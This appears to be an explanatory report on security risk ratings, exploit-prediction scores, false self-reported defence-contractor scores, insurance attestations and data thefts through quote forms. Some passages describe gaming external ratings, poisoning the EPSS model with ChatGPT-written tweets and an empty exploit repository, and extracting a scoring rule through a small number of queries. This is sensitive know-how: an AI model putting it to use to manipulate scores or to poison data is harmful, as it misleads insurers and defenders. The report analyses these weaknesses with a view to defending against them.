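2. It scans the addresses. The replies show which services are running, how the company has set them up, which software versions they use and whether any website certificates have expired.
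3. It looks for signs of infection, such as traffic from one of the addresses that suggests a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).
4. It searches breach reports and criminal websites for the company's passwords and documents.
5. It weights the findings and converts them into a number or a grade.

Because no step needs the company's cooperation, a rater can repeat the scan every day and cover firms the buyer has no contract with, such as its suppliers' suppliers.

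The bankers recommend ratings for a first look at a possible supplier, and as an alarm when an existing supplier's score drops sharply. They advise against using a rating as the only basis for choosing a supplier or setting the terms of cyber insurance. But Ferhat Dikbiyik, Black Kite's research chief, told Hinton (2026), in *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws*, that several insurers use the firm's data in underwriting and some require a minimum score before offering a policy. *Cybersecurity Risk Ratings Are Here To Stay*, an undated article from the research firm Forrester, reports that its analysts had not seen a customer turn down business because of a poor rating. The college that required a Bitsight score of 700 from its vendors would automatically turn down those that scored lower.

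### Wrong addresses, idle machines and hidden controls

Everything else depends on the first step, which the bankers consider nearly impossible to get entirely right. Automated attribution assigns some addresses to the wrong company and misses others. With shared hosting, several companies can use the same address, and the scan may not show which one is infected.

Ratings can mislead even when addresses are attributed to the right company. Large companies hold addresses for future use and keep old machines that they have cut off from anything important. A scan can't distinguish these from a machine that leads to customer records. The bankers complain that ratings treat all addresses alike, so a company that sensibly maintains its critical systems first can look careless.

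The scan also misses what happens inside the network, including staff training, login checks and the barriers that stop an intruder from moving between systems. Mike Lloyd of the security company RedSeal compared an outside rating to judging a building's fire risk from a photograph taken across the street (Krebs on Security, 2018). Insurers can ask about internal controls in a questionnaire, but then they depend on applicants' own answers.

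Ratings that count public breaches can be biased against banks, because the law requires banks to report more incidents than many other businesses do.

A hypothetical formula shows how these errors can affect a score. Suppose a rater starts every company at 800 points and subtracts 5 points for each percentage point of its addresses that run outdated software. One company has 40 addresses, 8 of which run outdated software. Six of those belong to idle machines with no link to anything else, and the other two belong to machines that hold customer records.

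| Event | Outdated addresses | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 40 | 20% | 700 |
| The rater adds 10 addresses of a subsidiary that the company has sold, 5 of them outdated | 13 of 50 | 26% | 670 |
| The company updates the two machines that hold customer records | 6 of 40 | 15% | 725 |
| The company switches off the six idle machines | 2 of 34 | about 6% | about 771 |

With a cut-off of 700, the attribution error alone would lose the company a contract. The last two rows show a different problem. Switching off idle machines gains 71 points, while protecting the customer records gains only 25. A real formula has many more inputs and would probably narrow this gap, but a rater can't eliminate it without knowing which machines matter.

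### Looking safer without being safer

Several steps of the rating process seem open to manipulation, in the earlier sense of moving the score without changing the real risk. A company could dispute an address to disown a poorly maintained machine that is really its own, and the rater has no view inside the company to prove otherwise. It could stop its servers from reporting their software versions without updating the software. It could also put its sites behind a content delivery network, which answers visitors on the company's behalf. This has legitimate uses, but it can also block the rater's view. Disclosing fewer breaches would also leave the rater fewer to count.

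All of these are inferences from how ratings work, not reported incidents. An anonymous comment under the Krebs on Security article gives a first-hand account of something milder. The writer, who claimed to be responsible for security at a company that subscribed to SecurityScorecard, complained of spending a great deal of time on the rater's findings to look good to other companies, while internal problems that the rater couldn't see remained. Nobody can check the comment, but it describes the incentive in the table above. It involves no deceit, since the company did fix what the rater had found. Any harm came from what the staff didn't have time to do.

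### The Chamber principles and the raters' case

Forrester hears from about as many supporters of ratings as critics. The two most common complaints are that wrong attribution or bad data unfairly lowers a score, and that disputing the score is tedious. The rater decides whether to correct the score, which gives it power over the rated company's business prospects.

*Principles for fair and accurate security ratings* (Voci, 2022) sets out the US Chamber of Commerce's principles, which deal with both complaints. Raters should explain their methods and let each company see its own rating and the data that changes it. Companies have a right to challenge a rating, and the rater should mark it as disputed until the challenge is settled. Raters should also publish evidence that their methods work, including their models' past performance, and give notice before they change a model. Whether a company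 buys the rater's services must not directly affect its score. Under the last principle, confidentiality, raters should not publicise individual ratings or give third parties details that could help someone break in.

The 44 listed supporters include the raters Bitsight, FICO, RiskRecon and SecurityScorecard, and large buyers such as JPMorgan Chase and Home Depot. The bankers tell their members to make sure raters follow the principles. However, the text provides for no outside appeals body and no penalties, so a company with a complaint still depends on the rater.

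Openness also lets a company see which signs to hide, as published credit rules do. The case for openness still seems stronger here than for credit scores, because attribution errors are common enough to be one of the two main complaints, and often only the rated company can spot them.

The raters mainly argue that visible carelessness tends to go with hidden carelessness. The bankers partly agree, saying that many expired certificates or unpatched systems could point to a lax culture. Krebs on Security makes the same argument using the credit bureau Equifax, which lost data on 148 million Americans in 2017. The intruders got in through a web server that Equifax had failed to patch, and they went unnoticed because an expired certificate had disabled a tool for inspecting network traffic. In 2018 Krebs found expired certificates on two of Equifax's public websites.

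An outside scan could well have found the unpatched server, though probably not the problem with the inspection tool. One company chosen after its breach can't show how well ratings predict breaches, because many firms with expired certificates may never be breached.

Rated companies can also be wrong about which addresses belong to them. Another reader of Krebs on Security, who had tried four rating products, told one rater that it had listed several addresses by mistake. The official registry still assigned them to the reader's company, which was glad to find out.

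A fair test of whether ratings predict breaches would record many companies' ratings on one date and count their breaches over the following year. It would have to account for company size, because a larger company has more computers to infect, and for reporting rules, because they affect which breaches become public. In 2019 the American Bankers Association described such prediction as "still in its early stages", held back by wrong attribution and missing information about internal defences. Its judgement is informed, but it represents companies that receive ratings and reports no test of its own. The Chamber's principle on validation puts the burden of proof on the raters, which seems right, since they hold the past scores.

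### The ExxonMobil score

In 2018 FICO, best known for consumer credit scores, began to promote a Cyber Risk Score that estimates a company's chance of a data breach in the next 12 months. The score runs from 300 to 850, and FICO said its uses included pricing and underwriting cyber insurance and judging suppliers. That October, FICO and the Chamber of Commerce used it to assess more than 2,500 US companies and gave them an overall score of 687. Only approved people at a company were supposed to see its individual score.

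In December FICO sent an email about a new feature for comparing companies that included a score for the oil company ExxonMobil. Krebs on Security reported that the score was 587, in the "elevated" risk category, and that the mean for large energy and utility companies was 637. FICO quickly recalled the email and sent a redacted version.

Douglas Clare, a FICO vice president, replied in the comments under the article. He wrote that the message was a notice to licensed subscribers, not marketing, and that whoever passed it on had broken the terms of use. He also wrote that the image came from a test system, that the score was not based on current or complete data, and that FICO supported the Chamber principles.

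If Clare was right, the 587 score is not a reliable measure of ExxonMobil's security. An underwriter who saw the email could not have known this, just as lenders could not recognise Equifax's faulty scores in 2022. FICO's explanation also doesn't resolve the confidentiality problem, because the email attached ExxonMobil's name to a poor score and the company faced the publicity whether or not the number was genuine.

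### Invented posts and an empty file

A security rating combines many findings about a company, while the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) scores a single software flaw. EPSS is a free machine-learning model that uses public signals to estimate the probability of observing attempts to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. Security teams use it to decide what to repair first. *Empirical Foundation*, published by Empirical Security, the company that now produces the scores, lists SecurityScorecard, Black Kite and the cyber insurer Cowbell among the organisations that use EPSS. A distorted estimate could therefore affect company ratings and insurance decisions, though the effect would depend on how much weight each firm gives it.

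*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, which went into use in March 2023. It uses 1,477 features of each flaw. Three of them count mentions on Twitter over the past 7, 30 and 90 days. Another records whether GitHub, a site where programmers share code, holds a program that exploits the flaw. The developers did not try to check what the tweets said or to filter out bots. Published exploit code, from GitHub and two other sources, influenced the estimates more than any other group of features.

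In *Exploiting Trusted Systems* (2024), Ido Ikar, a data scientist at the security company Morphisec, tried to deceive this model. He chose a 2017 flaw in IBM messaging software that had few mentions on Twitter and no exploit code on GitHub. He had ChatGPT write random tweets about the flaw and created a GitHub repository that was named as an exploit but held only an empty file. The model's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.14, which moved the flaw from the 41st to the 51st percentile of all scored flaws.

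Ikar's figures are almost certainly percentages rather than values on the model's own scale, where 0.10 means a 10 percent chance. Romanosky and Jacobs, in *Probability, Percentiles, and Binning*, put a 10 percent chance at about the 88th percentile in March 2022, so a flaw at the 41st percentile should have a far lower probability. Exploit Intel's 2026 entry for the same flaw, *CVE-2017-1235*, supports this reading. It gives the flaw a probability of 0.6 percent and places it at about the 70th percentile.

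On that reading, the chance of exploitation rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1.4 in 1,000. For 10,000 such flaws, the model would predict that attackers try 14 in a month instead of 10. The ten-point rise in rank looks larger because so many flaws have nearly the same tiny probability. The best cut-off in tests by Jacobs and colleagues was 36 percent, more than 250 times the manipulated estimate. A team using that cut-off would not have repaired this flaw, and neither would a team that repaired only the top tenth.

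Ikar tested one flaw without a comparison group, and he acknowledges that something else could have moved the estimate. His best evidence is that the estimate's history showed only one earlier change, more than a year before. The posts and the repository were part of the same attack, so the result doesn't show which of them worked.

The posts may have had no effect. *The Death of Infosec Twitter* (2023), by Cyentia, a research firm that supplied data to EPSS, reports that the firm lost free access in July 2023 to tweets about software flaws and saw no sense in paying for it. If EPSS relied on the same feed, the empty file alone caused the result. That would make the result slightly more worrying, because an empty file takes less effort to produce than a stream of plausible posts.

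Jacobs and colleagues, who built the model, had already written in 2023 that someone might poison the data from GitHub or Twitter. They had no evidence that anyone had done so, expected their many separate sources to limit an attacker's influence, and left a full investigation for later. A shift of 0.04 percentage points is broadly consistent with that expectation. But Ikar picked an obscure flaw with almost no activity around it, and false signals could have a different effect on a flaw already close to a cut-off.

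One public signal can move an estimate much further. *Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV* (Parla, 2024) describes how the second version of the model scored Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The estimate fell by more than 30 percentage points when an exploit for the flaw disappeared from Metasploit, a public toolkit for testing break-ins, and recovered when the exploit returned about 25 days later. Other exploit code was appearing on GitHub throughout, and the flaw itself hadn't changed. Parla doesn't present this as manipulation, but an attacker who wanted defenders to neglect a flaw would look for this kind of drop. Planting false posts and files, by contrast, only helps someone who wants to raise an estimate and waste defenders' time.

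Later versions of EPSS changed some of the inputs. Version 4, released in March 2025, added mentions from hundreds of websites and news feeds and dropped a handful of unnamed sources that had stopped updating, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. If Twitter was among the dropped sources, invented tweets no longer affect the scores, although an attacker could try to place invented text on the websites instead. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5, released in June 2026, has a better classifier for recognising published exploit code, which should probably reject an empty file. Both announcements present the changes as improvements in accuracy, and neither mentions defence against manipulation as a purpose.

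In 2026, after Ikar's experiment had ended, Exploit Intel still listed his repository among the exploits for the flaw, with the label "STUB". Software that only counts exploits may include the entry, although a person who reads the label can discount it.

EPSS scores can at least be checked against what happened later, because they are public. In a test on December 2022 data, Jacobs and colleagues found that a cut-off of 36 percent selected 3.5 percent of all flaws. Attackers tried to exploit 78.5 percent of the selected flaws in the following month, and these made up 67.8 percent of all the flaws they tried to exploit.

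An independent check by Parla found weaker performance. It covered 250 flaws that the US government added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities between March 2023 and July 2024. Just before they joined the list, the model gave more than two thirds of them an estimate below 36 percent. This is compatible with the developers' result because the two tests covered different cases. Parla examined flaws around the time of their official confirmation, when early warning is most valuable, while the developers tested the model on every published flaw, including old ones with a long record of attacks. Parla's sample also contains only flaws that attackers used, so it can't show how many false alarms the model avoids.

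### Black Kite's scan of 18,160 AI suppliers

In November 2026 Black Kite published an outside scan of 18,160 companies that supply AI products. The scan covered the companies' ordinary cyber security, not the danger from their AI systems, which an AI-risk rating tries to score. Nearly half of the suppliers with a recorded headcount had ten employees or fewer.

Hinton reports that 34.2 percent had at least one unrepaired critical flaw and 61.7 percent had weak protection against forged emails. Black Kite found that 9.8 percent had a flaw on the government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Employee logins from 6.8 percent appeared in criminals' records of stolen passwords.

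The first of these figures comes from comparing software version numbers with lists of known flaws. Black Kite didn't test whether an attacker could use the flaws. A software maker sometimes repairs a flaw without changing the version number, so a scan may report a flaw that is no longer there.

Black Kite went beyond version numbers for one flaw, Rapid Reset, which lets an attacker knock a web service offline only if the server has the HTTP/2 feature switched on. Based on version numbers, 2,902 companies appeared vulnerable, and Black Kite then checked directly for HTTP/2.

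| Result of the direct check | Companies |
|---|---|
| Feature switched on, exposure confirmed | 963 |
| Feature switched off on every system checked | 1,059 |
| Behind a content delivery network, impossible to verify | 880 |

Black Kite could check 2,022 companies and confirmed that 963 of them, or 48 percent, were exposed. It counted only those 963 in its results. If it had counted every company flagged by version number, the share of suppliers with a known exploited flaw would have been at least 16 percent instead of 9.8 percent.

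This evidence doesn't justify halving the 34.2 percent. Rapid Reset depends on a feature that an administrator can turn off, which isn't true of every flaw, and Dikbiyik called it "the stricter case". He didn't describe a similar check for the other findings, so their error rate could be higher or lower. The check also couldn't reach 880 companies, which shows that a content delivery network can leave a rater without an answer, whatever a company's reason for using one.

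Company size affects the results too. Stolen logins turned up at 1.7 percent of suppliers with ten or fewer employees and at 60 percent of those with more than 1,000. Larger companies have more computers to infect, and Black Kite hasn't calculated the rate per employee. An insurer that applied the raw finding to all applicants would penalise companies partly for being large.

Black Kite sells ratings based on scans like this one, and its report recommends the kind of continuous monitoring it offers, so it has a commercial reason to find problems. But its research chief, Dikbiyik, said the signs of botnets and unusual traffic were leads for a conversation, and described a critical-flaw finding as "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole". An underwriter can phone the supplier to find out whether a flag reflects a real problem, but this check doesn't happen when an insurer refuses every company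 below a minimum score.

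## Self-reported security scores in contracts and insurance, 2020 to 2026

External scans can't detect most of a company's internal defences, so many buyers and insurers ask the company to describe them. The calculators that turn these answers into a score or a decision follow fixed rules that a clerk could apply by hand, and they are not AI. Cases involving these calculators are the best-documented examples of false inputs to a score used in procurement, because lawsuits have made public both the reported score and a more accurate one.

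### How the US defence supplier score works

Companies that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information for the US military must meet 110 security requirements written by NIST. The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology, Version 1.2.1* (2020) sets out how to score their compliance. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement it hasn't met, with larger deductions for gaps that could do more harm. The counts below come from a guide for contractors by the company SSE.

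| Points lost | Number of requirements | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | Not limiting access to authorised users |
| 3 | 14 | Leaving sensitive data on a mobile device unencrypted |
| 1 | 51 | Letting people reuse old user identifiers too soon |
| No score possible | 1 | Having no written security plan for the system |

A contractor that fails every scored requirement loses 44 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 51 × 1 = 313 points, which gives the lowest possible score of −203.

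Only two requirements can earn partial credit. One is multi-factor authentication, which makes users prove their identity with something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. A contractor loses 5 points if nobody uses it and 3 if only remote users and administrators do. In general, a partly finished requirement counts as unmet, even if the contractor has a plan to finish it. But a requirement counts as met if the only gap is a "temporary deficiency" that the contractor is already fixing, or an isolated exception such as an old factory machine. In a self-assessment, someone who works for the contractor decides which gaps are temporary.

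Contractors score their own security and post the results in a government database, so the Department of Defense assigns these scores "Low" confidence. Department staff can carry out a "Medium" assessment by reviewing the security plan, or a "High" one by examining evidence and watching demonstrations.

To win a new award, a contractor needs a score no more than three years old, according to the government's *NIST Requirement Notice*. There is no universal pass mark, so a company with a poor score can in principle still win a contract. But Derek Kernus, whose company sells compliance services, said in ExecutiveBiz's *Aethon Security CEO on Why Contractors Can't Pause CMMC* that contracting officers consider the scores when they make awards, and that large contractors weigh a company's security when they choose subcontractors. A low score is also a written record that the company hasn't met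 a requirement of its contract.

### A gap of 246 points at MORSECORP

MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, worked for the Army and the Air Force. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104, only six points below the maximum. In July 2022 an outside cybersecurity consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. These facts come from the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million to Settle Cybersecurity*, and the company admitted them. The gap was

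104 − (−142) = 246 points

or 79 percent of the distance between the best possible score and the worst.

MORSECORP is commonly said to have had about 22 percent of the controls in place, which would be 24 of the 110. This fits the consultant's score of −142, which is 252 points below the maximum. At the average deduction of about 2.9 points, missing the other 86 controls would lower the score by roughly 247 points.

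MORSECORP didn't correct its score when it heard from the consultant. In January 2023 its head of security sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. The complaint alleged that the company had won contracts worth tens of millions of dollars by misrepresenting its security, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ's Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*. The company updated its score in June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which the whistleblower received $851,000.

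It isn't clear how MORSECORP arrived at 104. The scoring method relies on a written security plan, and the company had no consolidated plan for each of its systems until the month it reported the score. Someone may have made the number up or counted half-finished work as complete. The company's eleven-month delay in updating the score after the consultant's report is harder to excuse. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) identifies the case as the first False Claims Act settlement based on a defence contractor's failure to update its score promptly after a lower outside assessment.

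### Georgia Tech, LOGZONE and ILC

In December 2020, Georgia Tech and its contracting affiliate reported a security score of 98 for the whole campus. According to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000 to Resolve Civil Cyber-Fraud*, the government alleged that there was no campus-wide computer system and that the score applied to a "fictitious" environment. It also alleged that a laboratory doing cyber-defence research for the military ran no antivirus software until December 2021. The affiliate settled in 2025 without any finding of liability.

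LOGZONE, a small logistics company in Alabama, scored its own security at a perfect 110 in October 2021. Government assessors scored it at −170 in February 2024, a difference of 280 points. Mondaq's *Logged Out* reports that LOGZONE received about $682,000 under the two Navy contracts concerned. In June 2026 it agreed to pay $507,144, about 74 percent of that amount. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act* describes the claims as allegations only. The two assessments were also 28 months apart, so some of the gap could reflect a real decline in security, though 280 points would be a large decline.

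In the largest settlement so far, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, which make defence and aerospace equipment, agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million. The government alleged that neither company had a valid score, because ILC Astrospace had never posted a current assessment and ILC Dover's didn't follow the rules, and that both were therefore ineligible for some contracts. Consultants had told the companies in 2018 and again in 2024 that dozens of controls were missing. The consultants' findings would have produced scores of −59 and 21, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The companies admitted no liability. Their parent, Ingersoll Rand, bought ILC Dover in June 2024 and said it had fixed the problems by that October (Starks, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government over allegedly failing to meet*, 2026).

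| Contractor | Reported score | Other assessment | How the case began | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | 104 | −142 (consultant) | Whistleblower | $4.6 million |
| Georgia Tech affiliate | 98 | None published | Whistleblowers | $875,000 |
| LOGZONE | 110 | −170 (government) | Government assessment | $507,144 |
| ILC companies | None valid | −59, later 21 (from consultants' findings) | Whistleblower | $13 million |

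Payments don't rise with the gap between a company's reported and actual scores. LOGZONE had a larger gap than MORSECORP but paid about a ninth as much, probably because the government measures its loss by what it spent on the contracts.

### Outside certification and its suspension

The Department of Defense introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to reduce its reliance on contractors' own accounts of their security. It began a phased rollout on 10 November 2025. Phase 1 required self-assessments. Phase 2, due a year later, would have required many contractors that handle sensitive information to obtain a certificate from an accredited outside assessor.

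On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase 2 before it began, arguing that the cost was driving innovative companies out of defence work, as MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* reports. A memo of 3 September told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments. The self-assessments remain, along with selected assessments by government staff. In late October a task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the suspension was still in place when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November.

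One of them, the head of a five-person company, had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, an outside assessment and any repairs needed to pass. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that he wanted the government to mark clearly which information needs protection, so that fewer companies would have to pay, and that he did not want a lower standard.

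Many contractors are pursuing certification anyway. In a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, which performs the assessments, 78.2 percent of respondents were still working towards certification or already had it. Redspin has an interest in that result, and its respondents may be more committed to certification than most contractors. But large contractors can require certificates from their subcontractors whatever the government does, and *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*, published by MeriTalk, reports that only 23.3 percent of those surveyed were relaxing their requirements.

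An outside assessor would very probably have caught the errors in MORSECORP's and LOGZONE's scores, since 250 points' worth of missing controls would be hard to miss when checking the evidence. Smaller or later failures are harder to catch. A certificate lasts three years, and between assessments the department again relies on the company's own yearly affirmation that it still complies. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants the programme to focus less on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

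An assessor who works from a company's security plan can also miss systems that the plan leaves out, such as a cloud provider where engineers store defence drawings. A company that pays its own assessor can choose one with a reputation for leniency. The ILC whistleblower also sued an accredited assessor that had done work for ILC. The government didn't join that claim and the whistleblower has dropped it, so it isn't evidence that the assessor did anything wrong.

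Even an accurate certificate only shows that a company has the required controls. It doesn't show that they would stop a determined intruder.

### Multi-factor authentication on insurance forms

Cyber insurers' application forms ask about backups, staff training and software updates, but the question on multi-factor authentication became especially important as ransomware losses grew. Ransomware attackers lock a company's files and demand payment, and they often get in with a stolen password. By 2022 many insurers would refuse an applicant who reported not using multi-factor authentication, so the form worked as a simple scoring engine in which a single answer could decide the outcome.

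A yes-or-no answer can hide partial use of a security measure. A company that uses multi-factor authentication for remote workers but not for administrators inside the network might honestly answer yes to a vague question. The defence score at least distinguishes partial from full use.

Travelers, one of the largest US insurers, had a more detailed form that asked separately about multi-factor authentication for remote access to email, remote access to the network, and administrators' access to servers, backups and other equipment. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, answered that it used multi-factor authentication for all of these, and its chief executive signed the statement. In May 2022 ransomware hit the company. Travelers investigated the insurance claim and concluded that multi-factor authentication protected only the firewall, the barrier between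 the company's network and the internet.

Travelers sued in federal court in July 2022 to rescind the policy. Rescission treats a policy as though it had never existed, so the insurer returns the premium and pays no claims. Within about two months the manufacturer agreed that the policy was void, so the court never had to decide whether the answers were deliberately false. In many US states, an insurer can often rescind even over an innocent mistake if the true answer would have changed its decision.

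Insurers now check more for themselves. Some scan applicants' systems from outside, but they need access to a company's settings to check how its administrators log in, which was in dispute in the Travelers case. In 2021 Google introduced a tool that examines a customer's Google cloud systems and produces a report the customer can share with the insurers Allianz and Munich Re. This is much better evidence than an applicant's answer on a form, but it covers only what the customer keeps in that cloud, so insurers would still have to rely on the applicant's word about a server on its own premises.

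### Whether fraud law makes self-attestation good enough

The best argument for self-attestation is that it is cheaper and covers more than any alternative. A five-person company can fill in a form without spending $200,000, and it can describe controls that no outsider can see. Legal penalties are supposed to deter false answers. A contractor that violates the False Claims Act can owe three times the government's losses plus penalties, and a company that misleads its insurer can lose its cover when it needs to make a claim.

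The strength of this deterrent depends on the chance of getting caught. ILC and LOGZONE each paid twice the amount their settlements classed as restitution. Suppose a contractor gains as much from a false score as the government loses, and pays double that amount if caught. It profits on average if its chance of getting caught is below one in two. If it pays triple, the threshold is one in three. Legal fees, a damaged reputation and the risk of losing future contracts all lower these thresholds, perhaps by a lot, but a contractor could reasonably think its chance of getting caught was even lower.

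Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026) counts 17 settlements since the government began its campaign against cybersecurity fraud in 2021, 11 of them in cases started by whistleblowers. In one of these, Honeywell Aerospace agreed in September 2026 to pay about $2 million over a single network, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M to Settle False Claims* (2026). Whistleblowers are usually employees with some responsibility for security, so a company may never face a case if nobody there knows the true state of its security, or if nobody is willing to risk their job by reporting it. The ILC whistleblower claimed the company fired him for raising concerns.

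Some cases came to light without a whistleblower. Government assessors found LOGZONE's problems. Aero Turbine, a contractor that settled for $1.75 million in 2025, had reported its own violations together with its private equity owner, according to Greenberg Traurig. Self-reporting suggests that the threat of penalties influences some companies. But ILC allegedly knew from its consultants in 2018 that it was missing dozens of controls, and the government's claims run until October 2024.

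The threat works differently in insurance because a large claim gives the insurer a reason to check the answers. In a hypothetical case, a company saves $10,000 a year on a $1 million policy by falsely claiming to use multi-factor authentication. If it has a 2 percent chance each year of an attack that uses the whole policy, and the insurer would discover the falsehood and rescind, the lie costs the company an average of $20,000 a year in lost cover. A company that did this calculation wouldn't lie, so many false answers probably come from people who haven't done it or who fill in the form without asking the engineers. The threat of rescission does little to prevent mistakes.

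Rescission also comes too late to protect others harmed by the attack, such as customers whose claims the company may be unable to pay without insurance. An insurer that can cancel a policy after a loss has less reason to check the answers before it accepts the premium, although it would still have to pay for the investigation and perhaps a lawsuit.

Unannounced spot checks would keep most of the savings of self-attestation, because the government would only have to assess enough contractors to deter false scores. LOGZONE's case shows that such assessments can find a false score without an employee coming forward. They would have to happen sooner than 28 months after a contractor posts its score, though, because the contractor may be using a false score to win work in the meantime.

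## Exposed quote calculators and scoring interfaces, 2021 to 2026

The defence contractors that reported false security scores submitted them under their own names, through the form provided for that purpose. Many quote tools and scoring interfaces are also open to people who aren't applying for anything. These outsiders may be able to take personal data, work out the scoring rule, or submit a change that the server should refuse. Data thefts are by far the best documented, partly because companies have to notify the people affected.

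### The New York quote-form thefts

To make online quotes quick, several car insurers asked for only a few facts, such as a name and date of birth, and filled in the rest of the form with data they had bought from brokers. According to the New York Attorney General's account, which InsuranceNewsNet published as *Attorney General James Secures $14.2 Million from Car Insurance Companies* (2025), this "pre-fill" could include driver's licence numbers and details of other drivers in the household.

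Locke Lord's *NYDFS Alerts Insurance Industry on Cyber Threats to Auto Quote Functions* (2021) reports that thieves submitted large numbers of queries to the quote forms, using personal details they already had, and collected the new details that the forms returned. Clark Hill's *Hackers Targeting Insurance Instant Quote Sites* (2021) explains that some sites masked the licence number on the screen but still sent the full number to the visitor's browser, where thieves could find it.

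In December 2020 and January 2021, two insurers detected thieves on their sites because an unusual number of visitors were abandoning their quotes. The thieves wanted licence numbers and had no interest in buying insurance. New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) warned about a dozen companies in January and the whole industry on 16 February 2021. Dissent (2021), who writes for DataBreaches.net, quotes the warning at length in *Despite an alert from NYS DFS, some insurance companies*. Some forms gave out licence numbers without checking that the date of birth and address belonged to the person named, so thieves could enter a real name with any date of birth and any address.

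Insurers reacted at different speeds. Alfa Insurance noticed abnormally heavy traffic on 1 February, the same day a supplier warned it of the threat, and shut down its quoting system. It later notified 5,350 people. Thefts at American Family continued until 19 March, more than a month after the public warning, and the company notified 283,734 people. State Auto's incident began on 11 March, also after the warning, and the company took 20 days to detect it. By May 2021 Dissent had counted notices to more than 900,000 people across the industry.

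Years later, in November 2024, GEICO agreed to pay $9.75 million in penalties and Travelers $1.55 million, according to the state announcement that Dissent (2024) reproduced in *Attorney General James and DFS Superintendent Harris Secure $11.3 Million*. After GEICO fixed its public website, the thieves moved to a separate quoting tool for insurance agents, where they got most of their data on about 116,000 New Yorkers.

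Thieves used stolen credentials to log in to Travelers' portal for agents and obtained the data of about 4,000 New Yorkers. The portal didn't require multi-factor authentication, which Travelers accused a customer of lacking when it sued to rescind the customer's cyber policy in 2022. Travelers didn't notice the theft for more than seven months, until the company that supplied its pre-fill data alerted it.

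In October 2025 the DFS secured more than $19 million from eight other insurers. Insurance Journal's *8 Auto Insurance Providers to Pay New York $19M Over Data Breaches* (2025) lists amounts from $1.85 million for Hagerty to $3 million for Hartford. On the same day, the Attorney General announced $14.2 million from the same eight insurers. The two sets of penalties seem to be separate, because each company's amount differs between them and the Attorney General's running total includes only that office's share of earlier settlements. Together they would come to about $33 million, or roughly $40 for each of the 825,000 New Yorkers affected.

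Better monitoring would probably have stopped some of the thefts early. State Auto had no tool to flag excessive requests from one user, according to the Attorney General. Hagerty detected unusual activity on its quote site but didn't immediately recognise it as an attack on private data.

The attackers stole data but did not alter scores. They used some of the licence numbers to claim unemployment benefits in other people's names during the pandemic, and nothing in the state's findings suggests that anyone's premium changed.

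Locke Lord notes that switching off pre-fill temporarily solves the problem. For insurers that wanted to keep it, the DFS suggested web firewalls, limited access and CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles that keep out automated visitors. These measures slow mass collection, but a patient thief could still get some licence numbers. It would be safer for the insurer to keep the licence number on its own server, since it can look up a driving record and calculate a price without sending the number to the browser.

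### The Experian interface

In April 2021, Krebs on Security (2021) reported a similar weakness that exposed credit scores. Bill Demirkapi, a student and independent security researcher, was looking for a student loan when he found a lender's web page that checked eligibility through an Experian programming interface. He could reach the interface directly without logging in. It was supposed to require a date of birth but accepted all zeros, so a name and postal address were enough to obtain the credit score of any of tens of millions of Americans.

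The interface also returned up to four reasons why a score wasn't higher, such as too many accounts with consumer finance companies. Demirkapi looked up a friend of the journalist, with the friend's permission, and the score matched the one the friend had obtained from Experian. People who had frozen their credit files were protected.

Experian said it had confirmed a single instance and resolved it with the lender. Demirkapi had declined to name the lender because he suspected that hundreds or thousands of other companies might have the same weakness, and he complained that closing one page didn't fix the wider problem. Experian didn't answer the journalist's follow-up questions. The article doesn't report that criminals used the interface, and Demirkapi read scores but didn't change them.

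### How queries reveal a rule

Attackers can use model extraction to recover a calculator's secret rule even if the calculator leaks no personal data. The number of queries they need depends on the kind of rule.

A single price step takes very few queries to find. Suppose that an insurer charges more above a certain annual mileage, somewhere between 0 and 20,000 miles, and that a stranger knows the price at both ends. A quote at 10,000 miles shows which half of the range contains the step. A quote in the middle of that half narrows it to 5,000 miles, and each further quote halves the range again. It is about 156 miles wide after seven quotes and 78 after eight. The number of yes-or-no queries needed is

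n = log₂(range / precision), rounded up

For a precision of 100 miles this is log₂(200), or about 7.6, so the stranger needs eight queries. If the step is at 7,400 miles, a driver who covers 7,600 learns that understating the mileage by 200 is enough. An insurer would find such a small lie very hard to prove.

A logistic regression takes slightly more work. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant β, and converts the total into a probability p. Anyone who sees the exact probability can convert it back:

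ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + β

A model with 20 inputs has 21 unknowns, the 20 weights and the constant. Each query gives one equation, so 21 queries are enough to solve for all the unknowns, provided that none of the equations follows from the others. Starting with one imaginary applicant and changing one field at a time would work.

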